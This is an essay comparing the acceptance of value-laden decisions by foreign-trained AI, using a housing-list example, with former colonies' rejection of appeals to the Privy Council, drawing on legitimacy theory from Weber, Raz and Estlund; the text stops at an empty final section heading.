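# When communities accept value-laden decisions by foreign-trained AI: lessons from the rejection of distant appeal courts

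## What the question asks, and what legitimacy means

Public bodies and firms in many countries now use AI systems that companies built and trained abroad. Some of the decisions these systems help with are value-laden, meaning that they require a judgment about what matters or what is right, as well as facts. A distant decider is a court, body or AI system that does not come from the community it decides for. The community may find that such a decider applies foreign norms, which are standards of right, fairness or importance that the community does not share. Whether the community will put up with this is a separate question from whether it should. Former British colonies have faced both questions about the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council, a court in London that many of them abandoned and some still use.

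### A housing list

Suppose a housing authority has far more applicants than homes and uses a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text from enormous amounts of it, to rank them. The model is foreign-trained, meaning that its data, the people who rated its answers and its written rules of conduct come mainly from outside the country. The country's law gives priority to applicants with "dependants of the household" but doesn't define the phrase. One applicant shares two rooms with her seven-year-old son, her healthy seventy-year-old grandmother, and a twenty-four-year-old cousin who has lost her mother and has no work. The model has to decide how many dependants the applicant has.

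*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) reports growing interest in using language models to judge who should get scarce help first, such as emergency housing or treatment in an emergency department.

Much of the job is factual. A clerk could check who sleeps at the address, how old they are, what each of them earns and how much of the applicant's wage goes on the cousin's food, and a model that gets any of this wrong has made a factual mistake. But people who agree on all of these facts could still count one, two or three dependants.

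Existing rules and official practice support all three answers. American housing agencies calculate a family's income and rent using *§ 5.603 Definitions* in the Code of Federal Regulations, which defines a dependent as a family member, other than the head or spouse, who is under 18, disabled or a full-time student. Only the son qualifies under that definition. South Africa's *Extension of Security of Tenure Amendment Act, 2018*, which concerns people living on land that belongs to others, includes grandparents and grandchildren in an occupier's family if they live with the occupier and the occupier has a legal duty to support them. That definition, which took effect on 1 April 2024 according to the legislation site acts.co.za, could include the grandmother, but it does not list cousins. *Can I list my niece as a dependant on my RDP application?*, a reply to a reader on the South African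 news site GroundUp, says that an applicant for a government-subsidised house can list a late aunt's daughter if she relies on the applicant for financial support. On that basis the cousin would count too, bringing the total to three.

These rules show that a model cannot look up the meaning of "dependant" as it might look up a date of birth, because somebody has to choose whether to define it by age, legal duty or actual reliance. The rules serve different purposes, so they don't prove that Americans and South Africans hold opposite views of the family.

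The choice can divide a single society too. In 1973 the city of East Cleveland, Ohio, told Inez Moore that one of the two grandsons living with her was an "illegal occupant", because the boys were cousins and the household fitted none of the housing code's categories of family. She kept him in her home, and a court sentenced her to five days in jail and a $25 fine. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction by five votes to four in *Moore v. City of East Cleveland, Ohio* (1977). Justice William Brennan wrote that the ordinance showed "cultural myopia" because it made the family pattern of white suburbia the standard, when many poor and black Americans depended on a wider family to get by. East Cleveland was a local government, which suggests that foreign origin is not the whole problem.

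Counting dependants is only the first choice the authority faces. It must also decide what the ranking is for. American homelessness services put the most vulnerable households first, whereas medical triage often favours the patients who would gain most from treatment. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) observe in *Street-Level AI* that both rules grew out of social and political processes rather than from the task itself.

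### How a model acquires norms

A model's answers to such questions have four sources, and the housing authority controls one of them.

Developers first train the model to predict the next word across a vast collection of writing, adjusting its internal numbers whenever it predicts badly. The model learns how people use "dependant", including which relatives are mentioned near the word, on which forms and in which arguments. If most of the writing comes from places where grandparents live on their own pensions, the model will probably associate the word less with grandparents, though nobody chose this.

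Human raters then compare answers and mark the better one, and developers adjust the model to produce more answers like those the raters preferred. A rater who finds it odd to call an adult cousin a dependant will tend to mark down an answer that does so.

OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, has written rules of conduct for its models in a document called the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. According to Guo and Wolfe's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (2026), it covers conflicting instructions, sensitive topics and default behaviour, among other things. It also ranks OpenAI's own instructions first, those of the developer who builds a product on the model second, and the user's third, though developers and users can override most of the guidelines (OpenAI, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*).

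The last source is the deployer's instructions, which the housing authority or its contractor gives the model before any case arrives. The authority can write "count any relative whom the applicant supports", and a capable model will usually comply. But the instructions cover only the questions that somebody foresaw. Suppose nobody wrote anything about a cousin who has no money but minds the child while the applicant works. The model still has to rank the household, so it falls back on what it learned earlier.

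An experiment by Pokharel and colleagues demonstrated this fallback. They gave eight language models ten pairs of households, drawn from records in St. Louis, and asked which household in each pair should get long-term housing and which should get emergency shelter. The instructions mentioned need and available resources but didn't explain how to weigh them. When the researchers gave the models only each household's predicted risk of becoming homeless again, GPT-3.5 almost always chose the household at higher risk. The other seven tended to choose the household at lower risk, the reverse of the vulnerability-first policy that homelessness services follow. Because the instructions left the weighing open, the value judgement came from the model and depended on which model the researchers had picked. Newer models have since replaced these and may choose differently.

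One remedy is to take the missing norms from local law. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) recommends law as a guide for AI systems because legitimate institutions made it, but only as a minimum, not a full solution. In the housing case, for example, a model could follow the statute exactly and still have to decide what to do about the cousin.

Foreign norms are also a separate problem from unreliability, and making a model more reliable does not remove them. When Pokharel and colleagues had two small models each rank real St. Louis households twice, the two lists from the same model correlated at only 0.03 to 0.48, where 1 would mean an identical order. In their 2026 paper, they propose ways to measure such instability before an agency commits to a model, but acknowledge that these measures cannot detect a judge whose bias is perfectly consistent. An authority could therefore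 buy a model that gives the same foreign answer about the cousin every time.

### Advising, recommending and deciding

How much this matters depends on the role the authority gives the model. A model advises when it supplies information for someone else to judge, such as that a cousin lives in the flat and that the rules are unclear about cousins. It recommends when it proposes an outcome, such as a place on the list, that an official may accept or refuse. It decides when its output takes effect without anyone else judging the case.

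Official labels are a poor guide to whether a model's output is a recommendation or a decision. In St. Louis, caseworkers receive a vulnerability score for each household but keep their discretion, and they seem to use it. Pokharel and colleagues tested how well the main score predicted who received intensive help, on a measure where 0.5 is no better than chance. The result was 0.69 for single adults, 0.53 for families and 0.51 for young people. Some of the mismatch must come from which homes happened to be free, but a score that people depart from so often is in practice a recommendation. Even a recommendation may influence choices. In an earlier experiment by Kube and colleagues, 458 online participants chose between households, and seeing an algorithm's risk predictions nudged undecided participants towards lower-risk households. Where an official has two minutes for each file and signs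 whatever is on the screen, the model's output is the decision, even if the manual calls it a recommendation.

The Privy Council has had the same gap between form and practice since 1833. Formally, its judges only advise the Crown. *Judicial Committee of the Privy Council* (Ibhawoh, 2020) describes how they send a short report of "humble advice", which an Order in Council then puts into effect. In practice, they have acted as an independent court of appeal, and their advice has decided the outcome.

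### Two meanings of legitimacy

A decider can be legitimate in a moral or a sociological sense. It is morally legitimate if it has a right to decide, meaning that it is justified in deciding, whatever anyone believes about it. It is sociologically legitimate if it has acceptance, meaning that the people subject to it believe it decides rightfully.

Discussions of the second sense usually start with the sociologist Max Weber, who described modern rule by law as dependent on people's belief that rule-bound institutions are proper. The political theorist David Beetham gives three things to look for: whether those in power follow the rules, whether people can see their power as justified, and whether people consent to it. The psychologist Tom Tyler focuses more on how people come to accept a ruling that goes against them. His research points to procedure, meaning a chance to be heard, neutral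 and respectful treatment, and reasons they can follow. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri 2026) builds on all three.

People can accept decisions from an authority that has no right to make them. Abiri cites work by Fu, Xu and Zhang in China, where the forms of legality alone, without guaranteed rights or independent courts, made respondents see policies as more legitimate. This held even for censorship of online speech, although signs of fair procedure had a larger effect. Anyone who thinks censorship needs more than legal form to be justified will see this as acceptance without a right to decide. AI may gain acceptance in a similar way. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) traces the standing of AI systems to confidence in their design, apparent neutrality and demonstrated efficiency, and calls these "brittle foundations". Our applicant might accept her place on the list because a computer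 has no relatives to favour, which is true but doesn't tell her whose idea of a family the model used.

The reverse case, a right to decide without acceptance, is harder to find in a pure form, because people who reject a decider usually dispute its right as well. Abiri offers the example of social media platforms, which gave far more people the means to speak and organise, yet the public still came to question why a handful of firms should govern what everyone sees. The platforms performed well without being accepted, but they had a right to decide only if good performance confers one, which the critics deny. In a clearer, hypothetical case, an elected council defines "dependants" after public hearings, and officials apply the definition correctly and hear appeals. A false rumour that places are for sale then persuades half the city that the list is a fraud. On most views the council still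 has the right to decide, even though it has lost acceptance.

Abiri uses the sociological sense of legitimacy to distinguish an aligned AI system from a legitimate one. An aligned system pursues the right objectives and behaves safely in tests. A legitimate system has authority that the people living under it accept as justified. An aligned system may have no legitimacy, so even a "perfectly benevolent AI" might face a full-blown crisis of legitimacy. A housing model could place every family exactly where a wise local official would have, and applicants could still ask who gave a foreign company the authority to decide who counts as a dependant, which more testing would not answer.

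However, Abiri's wording conflates two questions about legitimacy: by what right somebody sets a system's objectives, and whether the public accepts that authority. Only the second is sociological, so a good survey could settle it but not the first.

### A court in London as a comparison

The Privy Council is a useful comparison because whole countries have argued over both matters in its case, and then acted. Britain's Parliament set it up in its modern form in 1833, and its jurisdiction eventually covered more than a quarter of the world. In the lecture *Same Law*, Rose (2026), one of its judges, counts 29 jurisdictions for which it is still the final court and 49 judgments in the financial year 2024–25. At least four of the five judges on an appeal are normally justices of the UK Supreme Court. Like the housing model, it is skilled, comes from elsewhere and must apply other people's rules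 where those rules give no clear answer. It has also drawn familiar complaints. Ibhawoh notes that as early as 1903, New Zealand's lawyers and judges protested that some of its rulings showed ignorance of the country's law and social conditions. But the Privy Council hears only a few dozen cases a year, after local courts have ruled, and publishes its reasons, whereas a model could rank thousands of households before any local person had looked at one. The Privy Council also came with British imperial rule, while a housing authority chooses its supplier.

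Three positions differ on what gives a distant decider the right to decide, and each implies a guess about what people will accept. On the competence defence, a decider is legitimate if it decides better than the available alternatives. On the membership claim, a community's members should settle its contested value questions. On the accountability claim, the people a decider decides for must be able to question, correct and replace it.

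## How former colonies ended appeals to London

For most of the Privy Council's history, a colony that disliked its rulings could not end appeals on its own, because the court's authority rested on British statutes that colonial parliaments had no power to contradict. In 1931 the British Parliament passed the Statute of Westminster, which let the self-governing "dominions", such as Canada, South Africa and the Irish Free State, end appeals. Other colonies generally gained the same freedom at independence.

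Many colonies kept appeals to London when they became independent. Harold Young (2020), in *Judicial Committee of the Privy Council: The Persistence of a British Colonial Institution*, sorted fifty former colonies by whether and when they ended these appeals. Twenty ended them at independence. Of the thirty that kept them, eighteen ended them later and twelve still had them in January 2016.

Most of the dates below come from Ibhawoh and from Mohr (2011), in *A British Empire Court*.

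| Date | Who left | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 1933 | Irish Free State | Britain had insisted on the appeal in 1922 |
| 1933 and 1949 | Canada | Criminal appeals first, then civil |
| 1949 | India | Two years after independence |
| 1950 | South Africa | Two years after the National Party won power |
| By 1966 | Most African colonies | At independence, on becoming republics, or soon after |
| 1971–72 | Sri Lanka | On becoming a republic |
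| 1985 | Malaysia | |
| 1986 | Australia | |
| 1994 | Singapore | After restricting appeals in 1989 |
| 1996 | The Gambia | Two years after a military coup |
| 2003 | New Zealand | For judgments given after 31 December 2003 |
| 2005 onwards | Barbados (2005), Belize (2010), Dominica (2015), Saint Lucia (2023) | Moved to the Caribbean Court of Justice |

Caribbean governments set up the Caribbean Court of Justice, a regional court in Trinidad, to replace the Privy Council. Guyana uses it too.

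Eleven independent Commonwealth states still send appeals to the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council in London. Sackman (2025), a British minister, lists them in *Privy Council Office Judicial Committee*, a written answer to Parliament. Seven are in the Caribbean (Jamaica, Trinidad and Tobago, Grenada, the Bahamas, Antigua and Barbuda, St Vincent and the Grenadines, and St Kitts and Nevis) and four are elsewhere (Mauritius, Brunei, Tuvalu and Kiribati). The answer also lists the Cook Islands and Niue, which govern themselves in association with New Zealand. The Judicial Committee's own list adds Jersey, Guernsey, the Isle of Man and fourteen British overseas territories, bringing the total to the 29 jurisdictions that Rose counted in April 2026.

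Some of these states use the court heavily. Trinidad and Tobago had 36 cases there in 2025–26, the most of any country for the fifth year running, according to Fletcher (2026) in the Trinidad and Tobago Guardian. Others have argued for decades about leaving, and voters in several have refused to switch courts. The Jamaica Gleaner's *Panton urges new KCs to help end Jamaica's reliance on Privy Council* (2026) reports that a retired head of Jamaica's Court of Appeal asked senior lawyers to help end the country's appeals to London.

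### Canada: who should govern

Canada's main quarrel with the Privy Council was over how much power the federal government should have. The constitution of 1867 let the federal parliament make laws for "peace, order and good government" and gave the provinces control over "property and civil rights". Almost any modern regulation affects somebody's property or contracts, so federal power depended heavily on how the judges read those two phrases.

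The judges in London read the provincial power broadly. For much of the 1920s and 1930s they allowed the federal government to rely on its general power only in something like a national emergency. In 1925 they struck down a federal law for settling labour disputes. In 1937 they struck down Depression-era federal laws on unemployment insurance, minimum wages and working hours.

Ibhawoh reports that critics complained the rulings strengthened the provinces in ways the founders of the federation had never intended. These critics wanted a strong central government, and Canadians who preferred strong provinces had less to complain about. The text of the constitution could support either reading, so the judges, like a Canadian court in their place, had to make a value-laden decision on which Canadians disagreed.

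Criminal appeals ended over a different issue, which was whether Canada had the power to abolish them. Canada had tried to do so in the 1880s, but in *Nadan v The King* (1926) the Privy Council held the ban invalid because it conflicted with British statutes. Mohr lists *Nadan* as the Canadian example among the rulings that most damaged the court's standing around the Empire. Canada passed the ban again in 1933, after the Statute of Westminster had removed the obstacle. The Privy Council confirmed in 1947 that Canada could end the remaining appeals, including those on the constitution, and Canada did so in 1949, twelve years after the Depression rulings.

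### New Zealand: a century from protest to exit

In the 1840s Ngāti Toa, a Māori tribe, gave land at Porirua to the Anglican bishop to support a school. The Crown formally granted the land in 1850, but nobody built the school. Half a century later the trustees asked the courts to let them use the endowment for a similar purpose. New Zealand's Court of Appeal refused. It held that the Crown was the legal donor, that the trust had failed, and that the land had gone back to the Crown.

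The Privy Council reversed this decision in *Wallis v Solicitor-General*. Macnaghten (1903), delivering the *Judgment of the Lords of the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council* for a panel of four, treated the tribe as the donor and hinted that the New Zealand judges had done the government's bidding.

The judges replied from the bench that April, and *The Outlook* printed their protests (Stout, Williams and Edwards, 1903). Chief Justice Robert Stout complained that the Privy Council "knows not our statutes, or our conveyancing terms, or our history". Justice Joshua Williams objected to being insulted by "four strangers sitting 14,000 miles away" and called the court an "alien tribunal".

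Williams could point to specific errors. The Privy Council had said that Māori in 1848 could sell their land to anyone if the Crown did not want it, overlooking an 1846 ordinance that made it an offence to buy land from them privately. In an earlier case, it had supposed that New Zealand was part of New South Wales until 1852, although New Zealand had become a separate colony in 1840.

But as well as accuracy, the judges were defending a line of cases holding that Māori had no title to their land that a court could recognise. *The Legal Environment of Salmond's Time* (Finn, 2007) finds that decisions on Māori land in 1901 and 1902 nearly always confirmed its loss. The "local law" that London had misunderstood was therefore largely law that settlers' courts had made to the detriment of Māori. Ngāti Toa could reasonably have thought that London understood the gift better, although neither court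 returned the land to them.

The judges were angry, but they did not ask to end appeals to London. Williams thought it "of the utmost importance" that a higher court could review their decisions, and questioned only whether that court should be the Privy Council as then composed. Justice Worley Edwards invoked the unity of the Empire.

Stout called for an end to appeals in 1908, according to Young, but New Zealand did not even adopt the Statute of Westminster until 1947. A Labour government proposed ending appeals to the Privy Council in 1987, then dropped the idea, partly because the Privy Council had upheld the state's powers over banking services and natural resources. The National Party introduced its own bill in 1996 but then entered a coalition with a party that opposed it.

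Before the 1999 election, which it won, Labour again promised to abolish appeals to London. Its 2000 discussion paper gave five reasons, including national identity, the cost of appealing to London and the small number of cases. The public showed little interest. A first consultation drew 70 submissions and a second drew 312, and both sets were evenly divided. The Courts of New Zealand's *History and role* records that Parliament passed the bill on 14 October 2003 and that appeals ended for judgments given after that year.

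The purpose clause of New Zealand's *Supreme Court Act 2003* combines several of the old complaints. It recognises New Zealand as "an independent nation with its own history and traditions" and calls for judges who understand local conditions and for better access to justice. It specifically names the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between the Crown and Māori chiefs, as a matter needing local understanding. A century earlier, however, New Zealand's own judges had denied that Māori had enforceable rights in their land.

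No ruling clearly caused New Zealand's exit. Young suspects that the government wanted a more cooperative court, and notes that the state's success rate in its Privy Council cases fell from 80 per cent in 1990–98 to 57 per cent in 2000–05. But Labour had made its promise before 2000. The Privy Council was also overruling New Zealand's courts less often, allowing 17 of 33 appeals between 1990 and 1994 and 11 of 48 in the next five years. Margaret Wilson, the attorney-general who carried the reform through, later denied that independence was the main motive and stressed the value of judges who knew the community.

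### Kenya: two years after independence

Kenya became independent in December 1963 with appeals to London still in place. Ibhawoh, in *Asserting judicial sovereignty* (2014), explains this as a compromise between African nationalists, who wanted to end the appeals, and white settlers, who mostly wanted to keep them. British officials also pressed to keep them. They spoke of human rights and minorities, but a major concern was the settlers' property.

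These officials doubted that the appeal would last, and disagreed about how to protect it. One department wanted a treaty that neither government could end alone. The Colonial Office feared that, under such a treaty, Britain would have to either block a Kenyan request to leave or appear to abandon the settlers. It preferred to write the appeal into the constitution before independence, while Britain still had a say.

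Kenya's final constitutional talks, at Lancaster House in London, kept appeals for a narrower range of cases, including those about the constitution and its bill of rights. These appeals went directly to the Judicial Committee instead of to the Queen, so Kenya could have kept them after becoming a republic. Mauritius and Trinidad and Tobago, both republics, still have such appeals today. Kenya became a republic in December 1964 and ended the appeals by law in 1965.

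Kenya had a legal grievance as well. In 1951 the Privy Council bound its courts to an Indian precedent on Muslim endowments, over the strong objections of officials who knew that East African practice was different. Ibhawoh treats this case as part of the argument for leaving. But Kenya could not act on it as a colony, and by the time it could, it had a government that objected to the appeal on principle. Malawi's leader, Kamuzu Banda, stated that principle in 1965, when he told parliament that having cases reviewed 6,000 miles away was "an infringement on our sovereignty".

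### The complaints against the court

Banda's objection was that an independent state should have the last word on its own law, so it would have applied however wise the foreign judges were. Ibhawoh identifies this complaint from sovereignty as the main justification that countries gave for leaving.

Others objected to who sat on the bench. Britain had allowed judges from the colonies to sit since the late nineteenth century, but most panels remained British. No African judge from outside South Africa joined the Privy Council until 1962, when Britain appointed the Nigerian Adetokunbo Ademola. Appointing more colonial judges could in principle have met this complaint, but the extra ones appointed between 1930 and 1950 did not quieten it.

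Objecting that judges don't know local law is different from objecting that they are foreign, because a foreign judge can learn the law and a careless local judge may not know it. South African lawyers doubted that English judges could handle Roman-Dutch law, which Dutch settlers had brought to the Cape. These doubts grew into a campaign against the appeal after *Pearl Assurance* (1934), in which the Privy Council partly overruled South Africa's highest court on contract damages. Defenders of the appeal replied that such cases were rare, that nobody had shown any harm, and that the campaign was motivated by anti-British politics.

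Mohr is similarly sceptical of the complaints about cost and delay. Irish politicians made them too, although Dublin is close to London and Irish appeals never took unusually long. Mohr concludes that such complaints often concealed a dislike of any outside court.

The last complaint was that Britain would not use the court for its own cases. Those went to the House of Lords, whose decisions, unlike the Privy Council's, bound English courts. Richard Haldane, who later sat on the Privy Council, told the House of Commons that it was "considered good enough for the colonies" but not for Britain. In 1930 a British committee considered a new court with judges from across the Commonwealth and decided that those judges "would hardly command the universal respect" that British judges did.

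This complaint was about rank and had little to do with quality, since largely the same judges staffed both courts. Ibhawoh suggests that it may have hurt the court's standing in Africa more than any other criticism, at a time when nationalists were demanding equality between nations. It also gave the colonies a strong reply to anyone who praised the court, because they could ask why Britain did not adopt it.

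Each of these complaints would call for a different remedy if made about foreign-trained AI. A supplier could answer a charge of ignorance with better local data, and a charge of being an outsider by hiring local raters. Neither would satisfy a government that objects to foreign control as such. A supplier that sold a system abroad that its own country refused to use would also invite Haldane's complaint.

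### The court that nobody wanted

Britain came close to testing which complaint mattered most. Imperial conferences discussed a new, stronger court in 1911, 1918 and 1930, but nationalists and supporters of a more united empire could not agree on one. By the 1960s, British officials were proposing a Commonwealth Court of Appeal to replace the Privy Council.

The plan, as Ibhawoh describes it, answered most of the objections. Judges from across the Commonwealth would sit on the court, travel to the countries whose cases they heard, and learn about local conditions. The court would also hear British appeals, so nobody could call it a court for colonials. Some supporters wanted it to enforce a bill of rights for the whole Commonwealth.

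Even its supporters saw problems. They feared that standards would fall if each country had a seat. New states had few experienced judges and might not want to lend their best ones for years at a time. Host governments might also try to influence which judges came.

African leaders largely rejected the idea anyway, along with the Privy Council, as a relic of empire. If the main obstacle had been ignorance, an unrepresentative bench or second-class status, the plan should have attracted more interest. Its failure suggests that sovereignty mattered more, but the evidence is far from conclusive. No such court ever sat, and British officials promoted the plan partly to preserve British influence, so African leaders had reason to suspect that it was the old court in a new form.

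Some former colonies have sought the last word through a regional court rather than a national one. The states that moved to the Caribbean Court of Justice (CCJ) still send their final appeals abroad, but to a court that their region created. In Ignite News' *Ali urges Caribbean countries to make CCJ final court* (2026), Guyana's president asks the countries that have not yet done so to have more confidence in it. Jamaica's justice minister wants a final court of Jamaican design instead, according to the Jamaica Observer's *Final court should be Jamaican, not Caribbean* (2026). Both want to replace London, but they disagree about whether the final court should belong to the region or the nation.

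### What triggered exit

Ibhawoh holds that politics, more than law, shaped opposition in the colonies to appeals to London. Kenya's case supports this view. The legal complaint of 1951 was real, but Kenya could end the appeals only once it was independent, and nationalism largely explains why it did.

New Zealand's experience also supports this, though its politics were different. Appeals continued for a hundred years after the fiercest legal complaint in the court's history. Then a party that had promised in its manifesto to end them, and had enough votes in parliament, did so within about four years of taking office. There was no independence struggle, and most of the public hardly noticed the change.

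Canada's reasons for ending appeals are hard to classify as either legal or political. Critics there objected to the rulings themselves, so legal complaints clearly mattered. But their concern was how much power Ottawa should have, which is a political question. Ibhawoh concedes in a chapter on Africa that legal and political motives are often impossible to separate, and the Canadian case supports this.

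Sovereignty also doesn't fully explain the exits. Every new state could invoke it, yet thirty of the fifty in Young's count kept the appeal at independence. Something else must explain why Kenya ended appeals after two years and Australia waited until 1986. In the cases here, either the law or the government had usually changed shortly before exit. Canada ended criminal appeals two years after the Statute of Westminster. South Africa ended appeals two years after the 1948 election, the Gambia two years after its coup, and New Zealand four years after Labour took office.

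Unpopular rulings still played a part, because they gave opponents of appeals to London an argument. Mohr points out that national courts also make decisions that people hate, but that these seldom lead to calls to abolish the court. When an outside court does the same, people say it is out of touch and question why they have it. That happened after *Nadan* in Canada, after *Pearl Assurance* in South Africa and, much later, after death penalty rulings in the Caribbean.

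Former colonies could take a very long time to end appeals to London. South Africa ended them sixteen years after *Pearl Assurance*. Australia's High Court refused to follow a Privy Council ruling in 1907, but the country kept some appeals for another 79 years. In 1921 Arthur Berriedale Keith, a leading authority on imperial law, declared the appeal to be "in process of obsolescence". The delay was partly legal, but the Privy Council also had supporters. Many businesses in New Zealand trusted it more than a new local court, and several minorities around the Empire saw it as a protection. It was also cheap for small states, since Britain pays for the judges.

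## The competence defence: a better decider has the better claim

Getting judges for free is a good reason for a small state to keep the Privy Council, but the court's defenders also argue that it gives better judgments than a small country could produce itself. According to the competence defence, this superior judgment gives the court a claim to decide. A company selling an AI system that outperforms local officials can make the same argument.

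### Practice and distance

In small countries, judges often know the people they judge. A barrister defending the Privy Council in the magazine Counsel, after a 2021 lawyers' conference in Nassau, observed that they even have to think about which social invitations to accept. Judges in London don't know the parties and have no interest in who wins. The barrister had acted in a case from Antigua and Barbuda in which a government minister dismissed a public office holder on the radio. The office holder took the case to London and won a declaration that helped repair her reputation. Distance also reassures foreign investors, and the Bahamas often cites the court when trying to attract them.

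But a country can get some of this distance without sending its appeals to London. The Eastern Caribbean Supreme Court, which serves several small states and territories, moves its judges around so that a judge from the British Virgin Islands sits elsewhere.

The barrister also argues that British judges have more practice. They are no cleverer than the judges of the Caribbean Court of Justice, the article says, but they come from a society of about 68 million people and hear far more cases, of more kinds: "It's a numbers game." AI developers could make the same argument with larger numbers, since a model learns from more cases than any judge will ever read. But people mostly get better at what they practise, and years of hearing British disputes will teach a judge a lot about contracts and evidence but less about what a grandmother in Antigua can expect from her grandchildren.

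The court's president defended it on different grounds. In *How do Judges Decide Cases in the Judicial Committee*, a lecture at the University of the West Indies, Reed (2024) responded to a visitor who suspected that judges' personal values settle the hard cases. Reed argued that several safeguards limit the influence of those values. The court streams its hearings, and more than 55,000 people watched one Jamaican murder appeal live. Judges must give legal reasons for their decisions, and those hearing an appeal challenge one another's reasoning before they publish. The court can also correct itself, as in a 2016 Jamaican case where it ruled that it had been wrong for decades about when an accomplice is guilty of murder.

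Reed's best example is a case from Bermuda, a British territory whose legislature had limited marriage to a man and a woman. Bermuda's courts struck the law down, but the Privy Council restored it because it read Bermuda's constitution as leaving the matter to the legislature. Same-sex marriage is lawful in Britain, so the judges were not imposing British law on Bermuda. But deciding whether a constitution leaves such a question to the legislature also takes judgement, and the Bermudian courts and one of the five judges in London disagreed with the majority on part of it.

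Reed also conceded that the judges do not generally have "significant experience of living and working in the jurisdictions we serve". They rely on local courts and lawyers to explain local conditions, and Reed had asked the British government to consider letting senior judges from overseas sit with them again. In the Jamaican appeal that drew the large audience, the court quashed the convictions because a juror who had tried to bribe the others had stayed on the jury. The defendants also asked the court to rule on how to interpret Jamaica's charter of rights, but it declined to do so until Jamaican judges had considered the point. The court was confident about what makes a trial fair and much less so about what Jamaica's charter means, which suggests that a court can be competent on one question in a case and not on another.

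The judges do not claim that their skill entitles them to decide, either. Reed said that whether to keep the court was entirely a matter for each country, and Lord Hodge, another of the judges, told The Gleaner (2023) the same. Two lawyers who defend the court, Roe and O'Kola (2026), likewise stress in *Privy Council 'colonialism'* that democracies have chosen it freely. In a reply also titled *Privy Council 'colonialism'*, Raznovich objects that consent cannot make up for an incomplete decolonisation. Both sides are arguing about consent. Deriving a right to decide from skill alone takes a philosophical argument, and the best-known one comes from Joseph Raz.

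### Raz's argument

Raz called his theory the "service conception", because it holds that an authority exists to serve the people under it. Peter (2019), in *Legitimate Political Authority and Expertise*, explains its main steps, which run as follows when applied to a housing official who uses a model:

1. The official already has reasons to act in certain ways, whatever anyone orders. For example, there is reason to house a family in danger before a family that is merely cramped.
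2. An authority's instructions should depend on those reasons, and not on the authority's own purposes.
3. The authority is legitimate if the official would act on those reasons better by following its instructions than by relying on personal judgement. This is the "normal justification thesis".
4. The instructions then replace the official's own weighing of the reasons. An official who reweighed every case, and obeyed only when the answers matched, would lose the benefit of having a better guide.

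Raz adds an independence condition, which requires that acting correctly on the matter be more important than deciding it for oneself. Suppose a matchmaking program could pick better spouses for people than they pick for themselves. Most people would still want to choose their own, and on Raz's view the program would have no authority over them, however good its record.

Checking an applicant's address and income easily passes both tests, because nobody has an interest in deciding these matters for themselves if they get them wrong. The meaning of "dependant" is harder. The model might fail the third step by misjudging what relatives owe each other in that society. Even if it judged correctly, the community might have good reason to decide for itself what counts as a family. Raz's condition concerns individuals, so extending it to communities takes further argument. But a defender of the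 foreign model has to show either that the extension fails or that this question isn't one the community had better decide for itself.

Under the theory, a decider could also have authority over some matters but not others, such as the safety of medicines but not burial customs. Raz returned to the theory in *The Problem of Authority* (2006) to answer critics who thought that political authority needs a special bond between rulers and ruled, such as consent or membership. He also accepted there that political authorities probably have less authority than many of them claim.

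On Peter's reading, being right by luck does not give a decider legitimate authority. Peter imagines a flight attendant who panics during an emergency and shouts random instructions that happen to get everybody out. The attendant had no legitimate authority, because that requires knowing what to do or being ready to defer to someone who knows. A model could be in a similar position if it matched good local decisions in a trial for reasons that would not hold in the next town.

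*Against Deference to Authority* criticises the fourth step, arguing that people would do better with an automatic habit of obeying that they can break than with complete deference. The paper is about the state, but its argument also applies to AI. An official could follow the model's ranking by default and stop when something looked wrong. If the official had time to notice such problems, the model would be recommending rather than deciding.

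### "What makes you boss?"

In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at identifying them, but he denies that this gives those people the right to rule. He calls the inference from expertise to authority the "expert/boss fallacy" and objects, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know exactly which operation a patient needs, but the right to perform it comes mainly from the patient's consent.

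Most people never consented to their government, so Estlund needs another test for political power. He asks readers to suppose that one religion is true. If knowledge gave a right to rule, its followers could rule everyone else, even people with sensible grounds for doubting the religion. Estlund rejects this because he thinks a justification for power must be acceptable from every "qualified" point of view. Reasonable people's objections count even when they are mistaken, unlike those of people who are crazy or vicious, or who think their race should rule others.

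On this test, a housing model could be right about cousins and still have no authority to decide, because an applicant can reasonably doubt that a foreign company's product understands family duty. The applicant would have less reason to doubt its arithmetic once anyone could check the sums. Estlund's objection therefore weakens the competence defence most on value-laden decisions, where outsiders have the most trouble proving that they know best.

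Estlund thinks competence matters. If fairness were all that mattered, a government could toss a coin instead of holding an election, since a coin also gives everyone an equal chance of influencing the result. People want a procedure that tends to get things right. Estlund's model is the jury, whose verdict binds the jailer even when it is wrong, partly because trials are reasonably good at finding the truth. A legitimate procedure must be better than chance and generally acceptable, but it doesn't have to be the most accurate. A local panel could therefore have a better claim than a more accurate model.

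*Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006) sets out Estlund's objection to giving economists more votes. The economist Bryan Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best", if true, is a much more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us". He also suspected that Estlund's test of general acceptability came close to assuming the democracy it was meant to defend. Caplan has a point against anyone who thinks that numbers alone confer a right. But his answer depends on the decider actually knowing best, and the people who would have to obey disagree about who does.

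Raz gave part of an answer in 2010, in reply to another critic, Stephen Darwall. As Peter reports it, Raz conceded that expertise alone does not create authority, but held that it counts when "mixed with other considerations", such as a need for people to co-ordinate or for someone to fix a vague boundary. The word "dependant" has a vague boundary, and applicants are better off if every clerk uses the same definition, so a body that can supply one has something to offer besides knowledge. But an elected council could supply one too, so the need for a single definition is a reason to have some decider but doesn't favour a foreign one.

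*Authority and Expertise* suggests how a follower of Raz might reach a conclusion close to Estlund's without the test of acceptability. An expert is useful as an authority only if people can identify what the expert requires more reliably than they can work out the answer themselves. In a society with many outlooks, citizens may have no reason to obey experts at all, or may have reason to obey different ones, in which case no single expert has authority over everyone. A supplier could overcome this problem for factual work by publishing test results that all sides trust, but for decisions about family duty the sides would first have to agree on the test.

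### Did distance produce better decisions?

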